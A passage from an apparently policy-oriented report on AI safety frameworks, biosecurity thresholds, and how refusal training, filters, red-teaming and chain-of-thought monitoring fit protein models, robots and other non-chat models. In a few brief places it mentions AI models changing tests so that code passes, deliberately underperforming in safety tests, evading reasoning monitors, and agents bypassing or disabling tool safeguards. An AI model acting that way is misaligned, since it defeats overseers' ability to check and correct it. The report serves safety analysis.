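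Meta also refers to its "most advanced models". It replaced its earlier framework in April 2026 and announced the change in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). It applied the new version to Muse Spark, a general model, which it tested before and after adding safeguards. Meta says it tested the model so extensively because of its broad reasoning about dual-use science, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Meta's researchers also built ESMFold, the older protein model that ESM3 slightly outperformed, before the company had a framework.

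G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, names biological design tools in its safety policy. The policy calls it "critical" to develop measures for these tools "over time", according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. G42 is only promising to work out the measures later, but it at least treats the tools as part of its responsibility.

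### What the frameworks have in common

METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies. All twelve include measures to prevent misuse after release, nine have capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The twelve don't include EvolutionaryScale, which developed ESM3, or any other company that mainly makes biological models. Improving the scope of these policies would therefore solve only part of the problem, because OpenAI's policy doesn't apply to a protein model made elsewhere.

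The policies also commit the companies to less than their length might suggest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

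A low score is less serious than it looks because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. The study also graded companies' written frameworks, which may differ from their practice, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since published new versions. For specialised models, the most relevant finding is that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks concentrate on risk categories chosen in advance and don't define processes to detect new threats. A company could therefore follow its framework fully and never look for an unfamiliar danger in a new family of models.

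OpenAI fully tracks a category of risk only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that OpenAI can create or adopt tests that closely track the potential harm. Language models have many such tests, but a new kind of robot controller might have none, so its risks could fail this condition simply because nobody had studied them. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list of risks that need more research, which currently includes models deliberately underperforming in safety tests.

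### Measuring help for novices

The biological threshold that companies agree on most is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this threshold as an emerging consensus among the Forum's member companies and outside biosafety experts. If a model reaches the threshold, the company should assess the risk further or add safeguards.

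One way to test for this is an uplift study. Suppose 100 people with no training in biology attempt a harmless laboratory task with help from the internet, and 5 succeed. Another 100 untrained people attempt it with both the internet and the model, and 15 succeed. The model has raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, or tripled it. The companies haven't agreed on whether that would be "significant".

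The result also depends on which tools the first group can use. If its members had last year's chatbot and 14 of them succeeded, the same model would raise the success rate by only one percentage point. OpenAI therefore compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses those available in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum warns that updating the baseline over time can hide a dangerous increase in what people can do with AI, but that a fixed baseline may become outdated.

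Some companies have thresholds for experts too. These were the main ones in May 2025, with Meta's expert thresholds taken from METR's comparison:

| Company | Help for people with little expertise or few resources | Help for experts or well-resourced groups |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert can reliably produce and deploy a weapon | None listed |
| Anthropic | People with basic science training get significant help with a weapon | Moderately resourced state programmes gain substantially, for example by designing new weapons |
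| Google DeepMind | A low-resourced actor becomes much more able to cause mass casualties | None listed |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill can carry out complex laboratory work | Skilled groups can produce high-impact agents or develop new ones faster |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled person faces much lower barriers to using a known weapon | An expert becomes more able to develop a new threat |
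| OpenAI | A novice with a basic technical background can create a known threat | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat |

The Forum found full consensus only on measuring help for low-skilled people.

### More attackers or worse attacks

A threshold for novices measures how many people could carry out an attack, but a model can also increase the harm that each attack does. A simple formula separates the two:

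Expected deaths per year = N × a × s × D

N is the number of people able to attempt an attack, a is the share of them who try in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the number of deaths from a successful attack.

Suppose 10,000 people could attempt an attack with a known pathogen, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, a tenth of attempts succeed, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The formula gives 10,000 × 0.000001 × 0.1 × 1,000, or one expected death a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

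If a chatbot explained the laboratory work so well that a million people could attempt the attack, expected deaths would rise to 100 a year. A protein model might instead help only 1,000 specialists, but let them design something that kills a million people. If they tried and succeeded at the same rates as before, that would also add 100 expected deaths a year. A study of novices would detect the chatbot's effect but not the protein model's, because novices wouldn't know how to use a list of amino acids.

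Two models can also cause the same average harm but pose very different risks. In this example, the chatbot leads to a successful attack about once in 10 years, and the protein model to one about once in 10,000 years. A society could learn from the first few smaller attacks and improve its defences, but it might not recover well enough from the larger one to do the same.

The two effects can also multiply each other. If a chatbot taught ordinary biology graduates to use the protein model, many more people could attempt the worse attack. The chatbot's developer might discover this. OpenAI, for example, tests its models with the best additional software available, and one of its thresholds covers models connected to laboratory tools and equipment. But the protein model's developer could test its own model alone and find nothing alarming.

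The novice threshold is a sensible first test for a chatbot, which is likely to be most useful to people who know least. People without scientific training greatly outnumber experts and are easier to recruit for a study. A model's contribution is harder to measure with experts because they can already do a lot without AI, and no one should make a new pathogen just to find out whether a model designed it well.

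OpenAI's framework has two levels of capability in biology. A model reaches "High" if it can help novices with known threats, and "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a new one. This order suits general models if they learn to teach novices before they can do original science. A protein model could reach the second level without ever reaching the first, so helping novices works less well as a first test for it. Before deployment, every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests, and if its scores are low enough, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it has reached neither level. If those tests consisted of questions, a protein model would get the lowest possible score because it can't answer them. The group would presumably notice and could ask for a deeper investigation, but the standard procedure wouldn't require one.

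Anthropic now has separate thresholds for known weapons and new ones. A model reaches the threshold for new weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and if the resulting weapon could cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Biosecurity experts have a similar fear about biological models, but the threshold covers the whole process from designing an agent to spreading it, and a protein model helps only with design. If design is the only step for which the team needs a specialist, the model seems to fall within the threshold's purpose, although a strict reader could object that it can't do the other steps.

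### What each technique needs from a model

Even if a company's framework covered a protein model, the company's usual safeguards might not work on it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists techniques for preventing biological misuse. Those mentioned in every member company's framework include training a model to refuse harmful requests and automatically monitoring its inputs and outputs. However, the Forum reports that developers had only theorised about using either technique for biological tools. Restricting who can use a model is common for both language models and biological tools.

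The table shows how far four techniques apply to other kinds of model. Its last column covers a language model that reasons in internal numbers and writes only the final answer.

| Technique | Protein model | Image generator | Robot controller | Language model that reasons without words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Hardly | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
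| Red-teaming in ordinary language | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Reading written reasoning | No | Usually not | Only if it writes out a plan | No |

### Refusal training

To teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests, developers collect examples of dangerous and harmless requests. They write polite refusals for the dangerous ones and helpful answers for the harmless ones, then fine-tune the model on these examples. They then use reinforcement learning, in which people judge the model's answers or another AI model judges them against written principles.

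The method depends on requests that reveal something about their purpose and on people or models that can tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one, and a protein model has neither. If a user gives ESM3 part of a viral protein and asks for the rest, the input looks the same whether the user is developing a vaccine or a weapon. The output is a string of letters, and even an expert may not be able to tell what the protein would do. The Frontier Model Forum says this approach remains theoretical for biological tools because it is difficult to decide what counts as a "dangerous output".

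A developer could train a protein model to return nothing when the input resembles a dangerous virus, but this would also stop vaccine researchers. The Forum lists an experimental alternative, training a model on plausible but false information about dangerous procedures. A protein model trained this way might produce certain designs that look right but don't work. An honest scientist would then waste months on them without knowing why they failed, and the Forum warns that the method could mislead legitimate researchers.

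Image generators are easier to safeguard because most take prompts in words, so a developer can put a language model in front of the generator to refuse dangerous requests. People can also usually judge a picture by looking at it. But someone who downloads the weights can remove the language model, which leaves no safeguard unless the developer has also changed the generator itself.

A robot controller that follows spoken or written instructions can learn to stand still when an instruction is harmful. This is harder when the harm depends on the surroundings. "Pour the bottle into the cup" is harmless if the bottle contains water, but not if it contains bleach and a child is about to drink from the cup. Refusal training for robots therefore needs examples that pair instructions with scenes, and these cost more to collect than text.

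Developers can use the usual training to teach a language model that reasons without words to refuse requests, because the requests it receives and its final answers are still text. As with other models, this training changes the model's behavior but leaves its underlying knowledge in place, so a user may get around the refusals with a cleverly worded prompt or remove them by fine-tuning.

### Filters on prompts and answers

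A filter is separate software that checks what users ask and what the model returns. It may look for keywords or use a second model to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. Anthropic uses model-based filters against chemical and biological misuse and exempts some trusted users, such as people who need to ask about pathogens for their work.

In principle, a filter can work on data other than language. Developers can train a classifier on any kind of data, including pictures and protein sequences, if they have enough examples of harmful and harmless cases. For pictures, they can ask people to label the examples. For proteins, the obvious method is to compare each output with a list of known toxins and viral proteins.

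A filter that looks for close matches to known proteins works for copies but may miss new designs. It might let through a model-designed toxin that differed from natural toxins as much as ESM3's fluorescent protein differs from natural fluorescent proteins. A better filter would have to predict a protein's function from its sequence or structure, which is one of the problems biologists are building these models to solve.

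The interface to the larger versions of ESM3 already has safety filters, so the Forum's claim that such filters are only theoretical for biological tools seems slightly too strong. They do appear to be rare, though, and they protect only models that stay on the developer's servers.

Safety checks on a robot controller have to be faster than those on a chatbot. The Forum notes that a classifier delays a language model's answers, which is a minor nuisance in a chat. If a controller sends ten commands a second to an arm, a filter has less than a tenth of a second to check each one. Simple rules, such as limiting the arm's speed or stopping it when a sensor detects a person, can work that fast, but a filter that had to analyze the scene might not.

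Filters can fail for language models too. A user can split a dangerous project into steps that look harmless, or spread the steps over several accounts. Developers respond by looking for suspicious patterns in a user's requests over time. For a biological model, this might be more useful than checking single outputs, because a long series of designs shows more about a project than one sequence does. But developers would still need someone who can tell a weapons project from ordinary virology.

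### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model do something harmful so that the developer can fix the problem before release. With language models, they do much of this through conversation. For example, a biosecurity expert asks for help with a dangerous project, rewords the request when the model refuses, and judges how useful the answers would be to an attacker.

OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of an imagined attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They include questions about troubleshooting lab work and tests of whether the model can use tools, for example to order materials online. ESM3 would fail every question, but this would show only that the tests were unsuitable for it.

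Testers of a protein model would have to generate designs with it and then find out what the designs do. Software can predict some of this, but the predictions may be wrong. Laboratory tests are more reliable but much slower. ESM3's harmless fluorescent protein needed two rounds of them. With a dangerous protein, the experiment could cause the accident the testers wanted to prevent. They could use a harmless protein instead, but they would then have to argue that the model's success with it predicts success with a dangerous one.

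Uplift studies adapt better, as long as the participants are experts. Two groups of protein engineers could attempt the same harmless design task, one with the new model and one with older software. The companies already know how to run such a study and would mainly need to change who takes part and what they try to make.

OpenAI also tests a version of its model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. If it plans to release the weights, it expects to include fine-tuning in its tests. This approach would suit any kind of model. For example, someone testing an open protein model could train it further on the kind of data that the developer had removed.

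Red-teaming in ordinary language works well for image generators because testers can type prompts and look at the results. Testers can type instructions for a robot too, but they need a simulator or a real machine to see what happens. They also have to vary the room as well as the words, because the same instruction may be safe in one room and dangerous in another.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

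Developers can read a language model's intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, or have another model read it, to look for signs that the model is cheating or misunderstanding its task. For example, a coding model might write that it can't fix a program and will change the tests so that the program appears to pass. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model more "monitorable" if it writes down such an intention than if it leaves it out.

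Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the model reasons in words and those words reflect how it reaches its answer. ESM3 does not reason in words. A developer can record each step as it fills in a protein, but the record contains only partial proteins. Similarly, an image generator that removes noise from a picture leaves a record of unfinished pictures. Some robot controllers write a short plan before they move, which a monitor can read, but the plan may leave out how hard the arm will push.

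The lack of a readable chain of thought matters less for protein models, because developers read one largely to find out whether a model is deceiving them or pursuing its own aims, and there is little reason to think that ESM3 does either. The danger comes from its users, whose intentions wouldn't appear in the model's reasoning anyway.

The loss is much greater for a general model that reasons without words. Such a model could do everything a current chatbot does, and every scope rule based on compute or generality would still cover it. Its developer could train it to refuse, filter its answers and red-team it, but could not read its reasoning to catch it planning to cheat. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, which it calls exploratory, include the ability to evade monitoring of the chain of thought. That criterion would not apply to a model with no chain of thought, so OpenAI would need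 another sign of the same danger, such as patterns in the model's internal numbers or in its actions.

### Where safety research goes

Company policies partly reflect what researchers have studied. G42 acknowledges in its policy, which METR quotes, that there is less prior research on evaluating and reducing the risks of biological design tools. A company can choose among published methods to protect a language model but may have to invent its own to protect a protein model.

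In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), Hernández-Orallo and colleagues examined research papers and media articles from AITopics, an archive run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They looked at how safety work was spread across techniques (the methods behind AI systems) and artefacts (the kinds of system people build). They concluded that the work focused heavily on certain paradigms and didn't do enough to anticipate future systems. The study came out before language models dominated the field, so it can't show how large the imbalance is now or which models get more attention.

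*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, is more reassuring. It found a wide range of practical safety work on existing systems, including work on interpretability (trying to explain how a model reaches its outputs) and adversarial robustness (whether a model still works when someone deliberately alters its input). Neither topic is limited to language. A method for finding which features of an image a classifier relies on might also help show which parts of a sequence a protein model relies on.

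Knowing whether developers can find a method that makes a particular model safer is more useful than counting the papers on each kind of model. If most of the serious risk came from language models, most of the research should be about them too, so the count alone wouldn't show whether researchers have their priorities right. For biological tools, the Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that developers could restrict access and filter training data, but that refusals and monitoring were still mostly ideas.

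## Biological models: safeguards and risk

Developers of biological models rarely report any safeguards, even those suited to such models. Epoch AI surveyed biological AI models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards for only 3.2 per cent of them. Many of the others may not need safeguards, and biosecurity researchers disagree about how much harm the most capable models could do.

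### How Epoch AI counted safeguards

Sentinel Bio, which had funded similar work in 2024, commissioned the survey. Epoch AI searched three databases of scientific papers for nine kinds of model, from protein engineering tools to AI agents that do biological research, and got about 34,000 results. A language model screened the titles and abstracts, rejecting papers that didn't introduce a relevant model and keeping unclear cases. After a similar check of the full texts, another language model extracted details such as each model's size, training data and safeguards.

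The final database has 1,196 models, including frontier language models such as GPT-5.2, because people also use those for biology. Researchers reviewed 72 notable models by hand. A model counted as notable if, for example, a prominent group had built it or other papers had cited it more than 100 times.

Epoch AI counted a safeguard only if the developer described a concrete action against misuse. Removing dangerous viruses from the training data counted, but removing poor-quality sequences or stating that the model's benefits outweighed its risks did not. This strictness seems right, since a developer can write such a statement without changing the model.

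Researchers checked every reported safeguard by hand, so few are likely to be false. Among models with no reported safeguard, they checked only the notable ones. The language model may have missed some safeguards, and developers may have used others without describing them in a paper. The true share of models with safeguards is therefore probably somewhat higher than 3.2 per cent, though safeguards would be common only if a great many had been missed.

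The survey also misses some models altogether. Epoch AI left out papers it would have had to buy individually (about 165, calculated by subtraction). Older tools that people still use are missing too. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, noticed that Epoch's data didn't include ProteinMPNN, an influential protein-design program. It came out in 2022, so the survey's starting date probably explains its absence.

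### Which models have safeguards

Epoch AI reports its results mostly as percentages and removes the safeguard data from the public version of its database. Researchers with a legitimate interest can ask for it. The numbers of models in this table are arithmetic from the published percentages, so they could be off by one or two:

| Practice | Share of all 1,196 models | Number of models | Frontier language models | Other models |
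|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% | 38 | 21 | 17 |
| Risk assessment before release | 2.5% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | 2.3% | 28 | 19 | 9 |

According to Epoch AI, 95 per cent of frontier language models have safeguards, compared with 1.4 per cent of the other models. Those shares fit a database in which about 21 of 22 frontier language models and 17 of 1,174 other models have safeguards.

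Epoch AI gives the figure of 1.4 per cent in a sentence about notable models, but it can't be the share of notable biological models with safeguards. If all 22 frontier language models are among the 72 notable models, there are 50 others, and 1.4 per cent of 50 is less than one model. Epoch AI also reports that 35 per cent of the 72 notable models, or about 25, have safeguards. Subtracting the 21 language models with safeguards leaves about 4 of the 50 others, or 8 per cent. Notable biological models therefore seem to have safeguards more often than obscure ones do, but still far less often than language models.

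Some of the 17 models with documented safeguards may not be protein or genome models. About 11 of them use what Epoch AI calls post-training safety techniques, such as teaching a model to refuse requests, which hardly works for a model that doesn't take requests in ordinary language. Epoch AI probably counts research agents among the 17, such as Google's AI Co-Scientist, which does take such requests and can be trained to refuse them. If agents account for most of the 11, the number of protein and genome models with documented safeguards is closer to six, roughly the number that filtered their training data.

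Of the 17, only about one filters requests or outputs while people are using the model. Such a filter protects a model only if users have to go through the developer's server, and Epoch AI found that just 3.8 per cent of the models in its database are available only through one. Universities build most biological models, and they usually publish their work so that others can check and extend it. Running a server with a filter would cost them money every month, whereas publishing the model files costs almost nothing.

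About one in five models in the database were built on an existing model, including 58 built on ESM-2, an older family of protein models. A safeguard in a popular starting model could therefore carry over to dozens of later models without any effort from their developers, as long as it survived the further training.

The situation doesn't seem to have changed much. Bengio and colleagues mention an earlier survey of 375 biological tools, only 3 per cent of which had any safeguards.

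### How many models need one

Epoch AI did not assess whether the safeguards work, and its survey does not show how many of the models without safeguards are dangerous. Almost half the database consists of tools for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, which researchers mostly use to develop drugs. A model that predicts how well a cancer drug will bind to its target may not need safeguards.

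The survey's main finding could be alarming or fairly reassuring, depending on how many of the 1,174 models other than frontier language models could help someone do serious harm. That number is missing. Suppose the 17 models with safeguards are all among the dangerous ones. If only 30 models were dangerous, more than half of them would have some protection, but if 300 were, fewer than 6 per cent would.

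RAND, a US research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, tried to identify the models that matter most in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, published in September 2025. They chose 57 leading tools for detailed assessment from a much larger set. Zakaria (2026), in the RAND Europe presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, gives the size of that set as 1,131, while *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, gives it as 1,107.

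RAND and CLTR scored each of the 57 tools on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores. A highly capable tool that its developer shares with only a few laboratories could therefore get a lower rating than a slightly weaker one that anybody can download.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools red and 15 amber. Red means high concern, and RAND recommends action on these tools. Several of them can, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity, which vaccine developers also need to know. Amber tools need a closer look before anyone decides what to do about them. The remaining 29 need no immediate action.

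Bengio and colleagues report that 8 of the 13 tools with high misuse potential (61.5 per cent) are fully open source. This partly reflects the scoring, since availability helps put a tool in this group. More tellingly, RAND and CLTR found no correlation between a tool's capacity for misuse and its accessibility, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. If developers were holding back their most dangerous tools, those tools should have been harder to get than the rest. A few developers do hold tools back. Google DeepMind, for instance, gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, its protein design system.

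The ratings are a way to decide which tools to examine first, and they don't come from laboratory tests. Thirteen of the 57 tools (23 per cent) were rated red, but RAND and CLTR chose those 57 because they were at the forefront of their fields, so the share among all 1,100 or so tools is probably much lower.

The index also doesn't name the tools it rates. Manlangit and colleagues take this to be a deliberate precaution, because a public list of the most dangerous tools would also help people who want to misuse them. The precaution is sensible, but it helps prevent outsiders from checking how many of the red tools have safeguards, which may be the most useful unpublished number. Checking would require both the index's list of tools and Epoch's safeguard data, and neither is public.

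Such ratings also go out of date quickly. Zakaria reports that most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore developing an observatory to assess new tools as they come out. A language model would sort technical descriptions, and experts would review the tools that look most worrying. RAND would publish summaries and share the details with trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that developers could use to estimate their own model's risk before release. The calculator would suggest voluntary safeguards but wouldn't certify that a model is safe.

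### Leaving pathogen data out of training

For biological models with public weights, the main safeguard is to leave data about dangerous pathogens out of training. A model trained without this data should contain less information about pathogens wherever it runs. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls this filtering the "safeguard of choice" for such models.

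Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, is the best-known example besides the open version of ESM3. Its developers left out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group including animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses can't infect people, and biologists study them widely.

Excluding viral data appears to weaken the models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) points out that ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers excluded viral proteins. That comparison is fairly informative because the developers also trained an unfiltered model of the same size. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed with the excluded data.

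But a poor score on a virus test doesn't prove that a model is safe. All living things share ancestors, so their sequences have a lot in common, and a model might learn something about human viruses from organisms that its developer considered harmless. It's unclear how much a model can learn this way, but if it could learn a great deal, the developer would have to exclude much more data to get the same protection.

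Once a model's weights are public, people with the right skills can undo the data exclusion. It may still be worthwhile as an obstacle that stops most people. In language models, researchers have found that making up for filtered data is much harder than removing refusals. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tested whether this also holds for biological models, which was still unclear at the time. The study trained several sizes of ESM-2 on data with different amounts of filtering and measured how well the effect lasted.

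Excluding data also disadvantages legitimate users. A laboratory developing a vaccine gets a model with less information about the target virus. One solution is to train two versions, publish the filtered one, and give the other only to researchers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. This means paying for most of the training twice, which a large company can afford more easily than a university.

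Excluding data from training is also voluntary, since the EU's rules on AI models probably don't cover models like ESM3. Another developer could train a similar model on all the available data and publish it, which would make the first developer's exclusion less useful.

### The case for less concern

The most thorough sceptical argument comes from Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the published research on whether AI makes biological attacks more likely or more harmful, and concluded that neither language models nor biological tools posed an immediate risk. They knew of no case of anyone using a biological tool to cause real harm.

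Peppin and colleagues argue, in part, that biological AI tools are less capable than they look. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well, but several studies found that its predictions were less useful for finding drugs than shapes measured in a laboratory. The tools learn patterns from data and capture little of the underlying physics and chemistry. Good biological data is also expensive to produce, and companies keep much of it private, so Peppin and colleagues expect the tools to improve less steadily than language models have.

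Once a design exists, an attacker still needs equipment, materials, money and skills that people learn mainly by working in a laboratory. Even Soviet weapons scientists, who had state support, struggled to produce new strains with the properties they wanted. Peppin and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They infer that the risk from biological tools comes mainly from states and highly trained users.

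This is a good argument against assuming that a better model leads directly to an attack. Nearly all the published studies test only a model's abilities, and Peppin and colleagues are right to ask for research on the whole path from an idea to real harm. Without that research, a rule might target a step that was never the main obstacle.

The argument that the risk is small is weaker. The absence of known misuse would be strong evidence of low risk if the crime were a common one, but it is weak evidence about an event that might happen once in a century, especially when the tools are only a few years old. And although 30,000 people is a small share of the world's population, it is still many people to worry about if one of them could start an epidemic.

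Some of the evidence is also old, because the language model studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Bengio and colleagues report that controlled studies and new tests have since suggested that AI systems can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, although larger studies still need to confirm this.

In the most striking newer result for biological tools, researchers used Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made 285 of these genomes in a laboratory, and 16 worked (Aharony, 2026, *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*). That success rate of about 6 per cent is low, but it is enough for a laboratory that can test a few hundred designs. The result weakens the claim that these tools can't produce anything new that works. It doesn't show that they could do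 the same with viruses that infect people, whose genomes Evo 2's developers had excluded, or that somebody without a well-equipped laboratory could do it.

Peppin and colleagues write that dismissing the potential for AI to increase biological risk "would be irresponsible", and they recommend paying more attention to models built for biology and less to general-purpose models as a whole. These sceptics would therefore change the scope of the rules in much the same way as the people they disagree with. Four of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which develop general language models and would benefit from that change, but most of the others worked at universities.

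### The case for more concern

Researchers who are more worried usually accept that an attack is unlikely and concentrate on how bad it could be. Hopkins, for example, fears more destructive attacks. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from NTI, a US organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a sophisticated attacker who uses biological tools to design something far more dangerous than a natural pathogen. The consequences could match the COVID-19 pandemic or be much worse.

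In CLTR's *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues raise the broader concern that people could misuse biological tools at several steps in developing a weapon. If they are right, a tool could reduce some of the practical barriers that Peppin and colleagues emphasise, as well as making the design more dangerous.

The formula for expected deaths in the discussion of company thresholds helps to show where the two sides differ. Suppose a newly designed pathogen would kill 100 times as many people as a known one. Expected deaths per attempt to make it would be 10 times higher if the attempt were a tenth as likely to succeed, but 10 times lower if it were a thousandth as likely. Hopkins and CLTR stress the size of the harm, and Peppin and colleagues stress the difficulty of succeeding, but whether expected deaths rise or fall depends on whether the greater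 harm outweighs the lower chance of success. Nobody has measured either number, and nobody can measure them directly.

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers lower barriers to misuse, rather than new pathogens, the most immediate risk. It says language models and open biological tools can help people find and understand research and solve problems in their work. Language-model developers already test how much their models help novices, and those tests are more relevant to this risk than any test of a protein model's designs.

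An update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the report's first edition, described the evidence on biological risk as "limited and contested" but noted that developers had added safeguards to their most capable models as a precaution. Developers of language models can do this fairly easily because they already control access to their models, but once a university has published a model's weights, it is mostly too late to add safeguards.

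### What better evidence could change

In an August 2026 post, Aharony and an unnamed colleague called for much more experimental work on what biological models can do. They argued that a catalogue can record a model's size, openness and safeguards without showing what the model enables people to do. Size is a poor guide to capability because larger biological models don't consistently outperform smaller ones.

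Several of the open questions affect which models the rules should cover. If general language models learn to work with raw genomes as well as they work with text, specialised models might become unimportant, and rules on general-purpose models would cover most of the danger. If specialised models remain necessary, the gap in those rules will remain. If dangerous abilities come mostly from data about pathogens, a test based on training data would identify the right models better than a compute threshold does. The test would have less of an advantage if models can pick up the same abilities from data about distantly related organisms.

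Researchers could answer some of these questions with harmless organisms. For example, they could train models with and without data on one family of viruses that infect bacteria, then compare how well each model predicts that family. A university laboratory could run such experiments, and a regulator would learn more from them than from another count of models.

Aharony acknowledges that the size of the problem is uncertain. One experiment could show that there is no gap, a few researchers might close it in a year, or closing it might require a whole new field. Specialised models might also add little to the risk if laboratory work remains the hardest part, and Peppin and colleagues hold a similar view. Some of the research could be dangerous, since an attacker could use a study of how well models design pathogens to choose a model. Aharony therefore wants strict security and doesn't expect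 researchers to publish everything.

Until such evidence exists, it seems reasonable to worry about a small number of biological models rather than all of them. The red tools in the RAND and CLTR index are the obvious place to start. Duties for every biological model in Epoch's survey would fall mostly on university laboratories whose models give no particular cause for concern.

### Agents that operate biological tools

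Biological tools have been hard to use, which has given them some protection from misuse. A user may have to choose among dozens of programs, prepare files in the right format, type commands and interpret long tables of numbers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from 31 July, warns that AI agents can increasingly do this work. These agents are general-purpose models with added software that lets them plan, remember what they have done and use other programs.

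A chemist who wants a washing powder enzyme that works in cold water could describe it to an agent in plain English. The agent would pick a protein design model, write the input, run the model, check the designs with a second program, and return the best five with an explanation. The chemist wouldn't need to know that either program existed.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes CLTR researcher Richard Moulange, who expects biologists to work this way within a few years. The Frontier Model Forum, citing a June 2026 RAND study, reports that agents in recent evaluations could already choose and operate biological tools at a basic level.

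A model that safety rules cover can give users access to one that the rules don't cover. A provider might test its language model thoroughly and correctly find that it can't design proteins. The developer of a protein model might correctly assume that few people know how to use its program. Both would still be right after an agent connects the two models, but users could then design proteins without knowing how to use the program. The Forum therefore recommends testing agents and biological tools together.

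Agents also change the dispute over practical barriers, because they take over much of the computing work that Peppin and colleagues counted among the skills an attacker needs. They don't supply a laboratory or the manual skill to work in one, although the Frontier Model Forum thinks automated laboratories that accept orders online could lower those barriers too. An agent could also help an expert combine tools and improve designs faster than the expert could alone.

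Adding safeguards to each biological tool probably won't be enough. According to the Forum, recent experiments suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable a tool's built-in protections. They can do this without bad intentions, because an agent may treat a safety check that blocks its task as another error to work around, like a missing file.

The Frontier Model Forum wants several parties to share the work of providing safeguards. For riskier tasks, an agent's developer could require extra authorisation, keep a log and have a person review what the agent plans to do. Monitoring would have to cover the programs an agent runs and the data it opens, because a harmful project may not show up in any single message. The Forum also mentions checks by companies that make DNA to order, which apply whichever model was used.

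Acting through the agent is useful because its developer often already has legal duties. A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must assess that model's risks, and the assessment could reasonably include what the model can do with commonly available tools. The rules on general-purpose models could therefore reduce some of the danger from a protein model without anyone having to decide whether the protein model is general-purpose.

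Testing combinations is a large task, though, because the 57 tools in the RAND and CLTR index form 1,596 pairs, and an agent might use three or four tools in a row. Developers would have to concentrate on the few combinations that experts find most worrying, which would require knowing which tools the index rated red. RAND plans to give its detailed assessments to trusted governments, so a government might have to pass that information on to developers.

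The approach also depends on people using a monitored agent. The Forum's members are mostly large companies, which run their best models on their own servers and can see which tools an agent calls. They can't see what happens when a user connects an open-weight language model to an open protein model on a private computer. In that case, the only remaining safeguards are those the two developers built into the weights before release and the practical difficulty of making anything from the models' output.

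## Image generators, robots, and ranking and scoring systems

Nobody has yet reported serious harm from the use of a biological model, but people already use image generators to make sexual pictures of real women and children. Scoring systems have caused harm for longer, though less visibly, and robots that follow spoken instructions are too new to have much of a record. Where harm has happened, it may or may not be because a safety rule left the model out.

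### Image and video generators

In the EU, most large models that turn text into pictures or video count as general-purpose, but many of the versions people use do not. A hobbyist might fine-tune a large generator for a few hours until it draws one particular actress convincingly. That is far too little training to make the hobbyist a provider under the Commission's one-third rule, and someone who builds a phone app around the result has no duties under the rules on models either.

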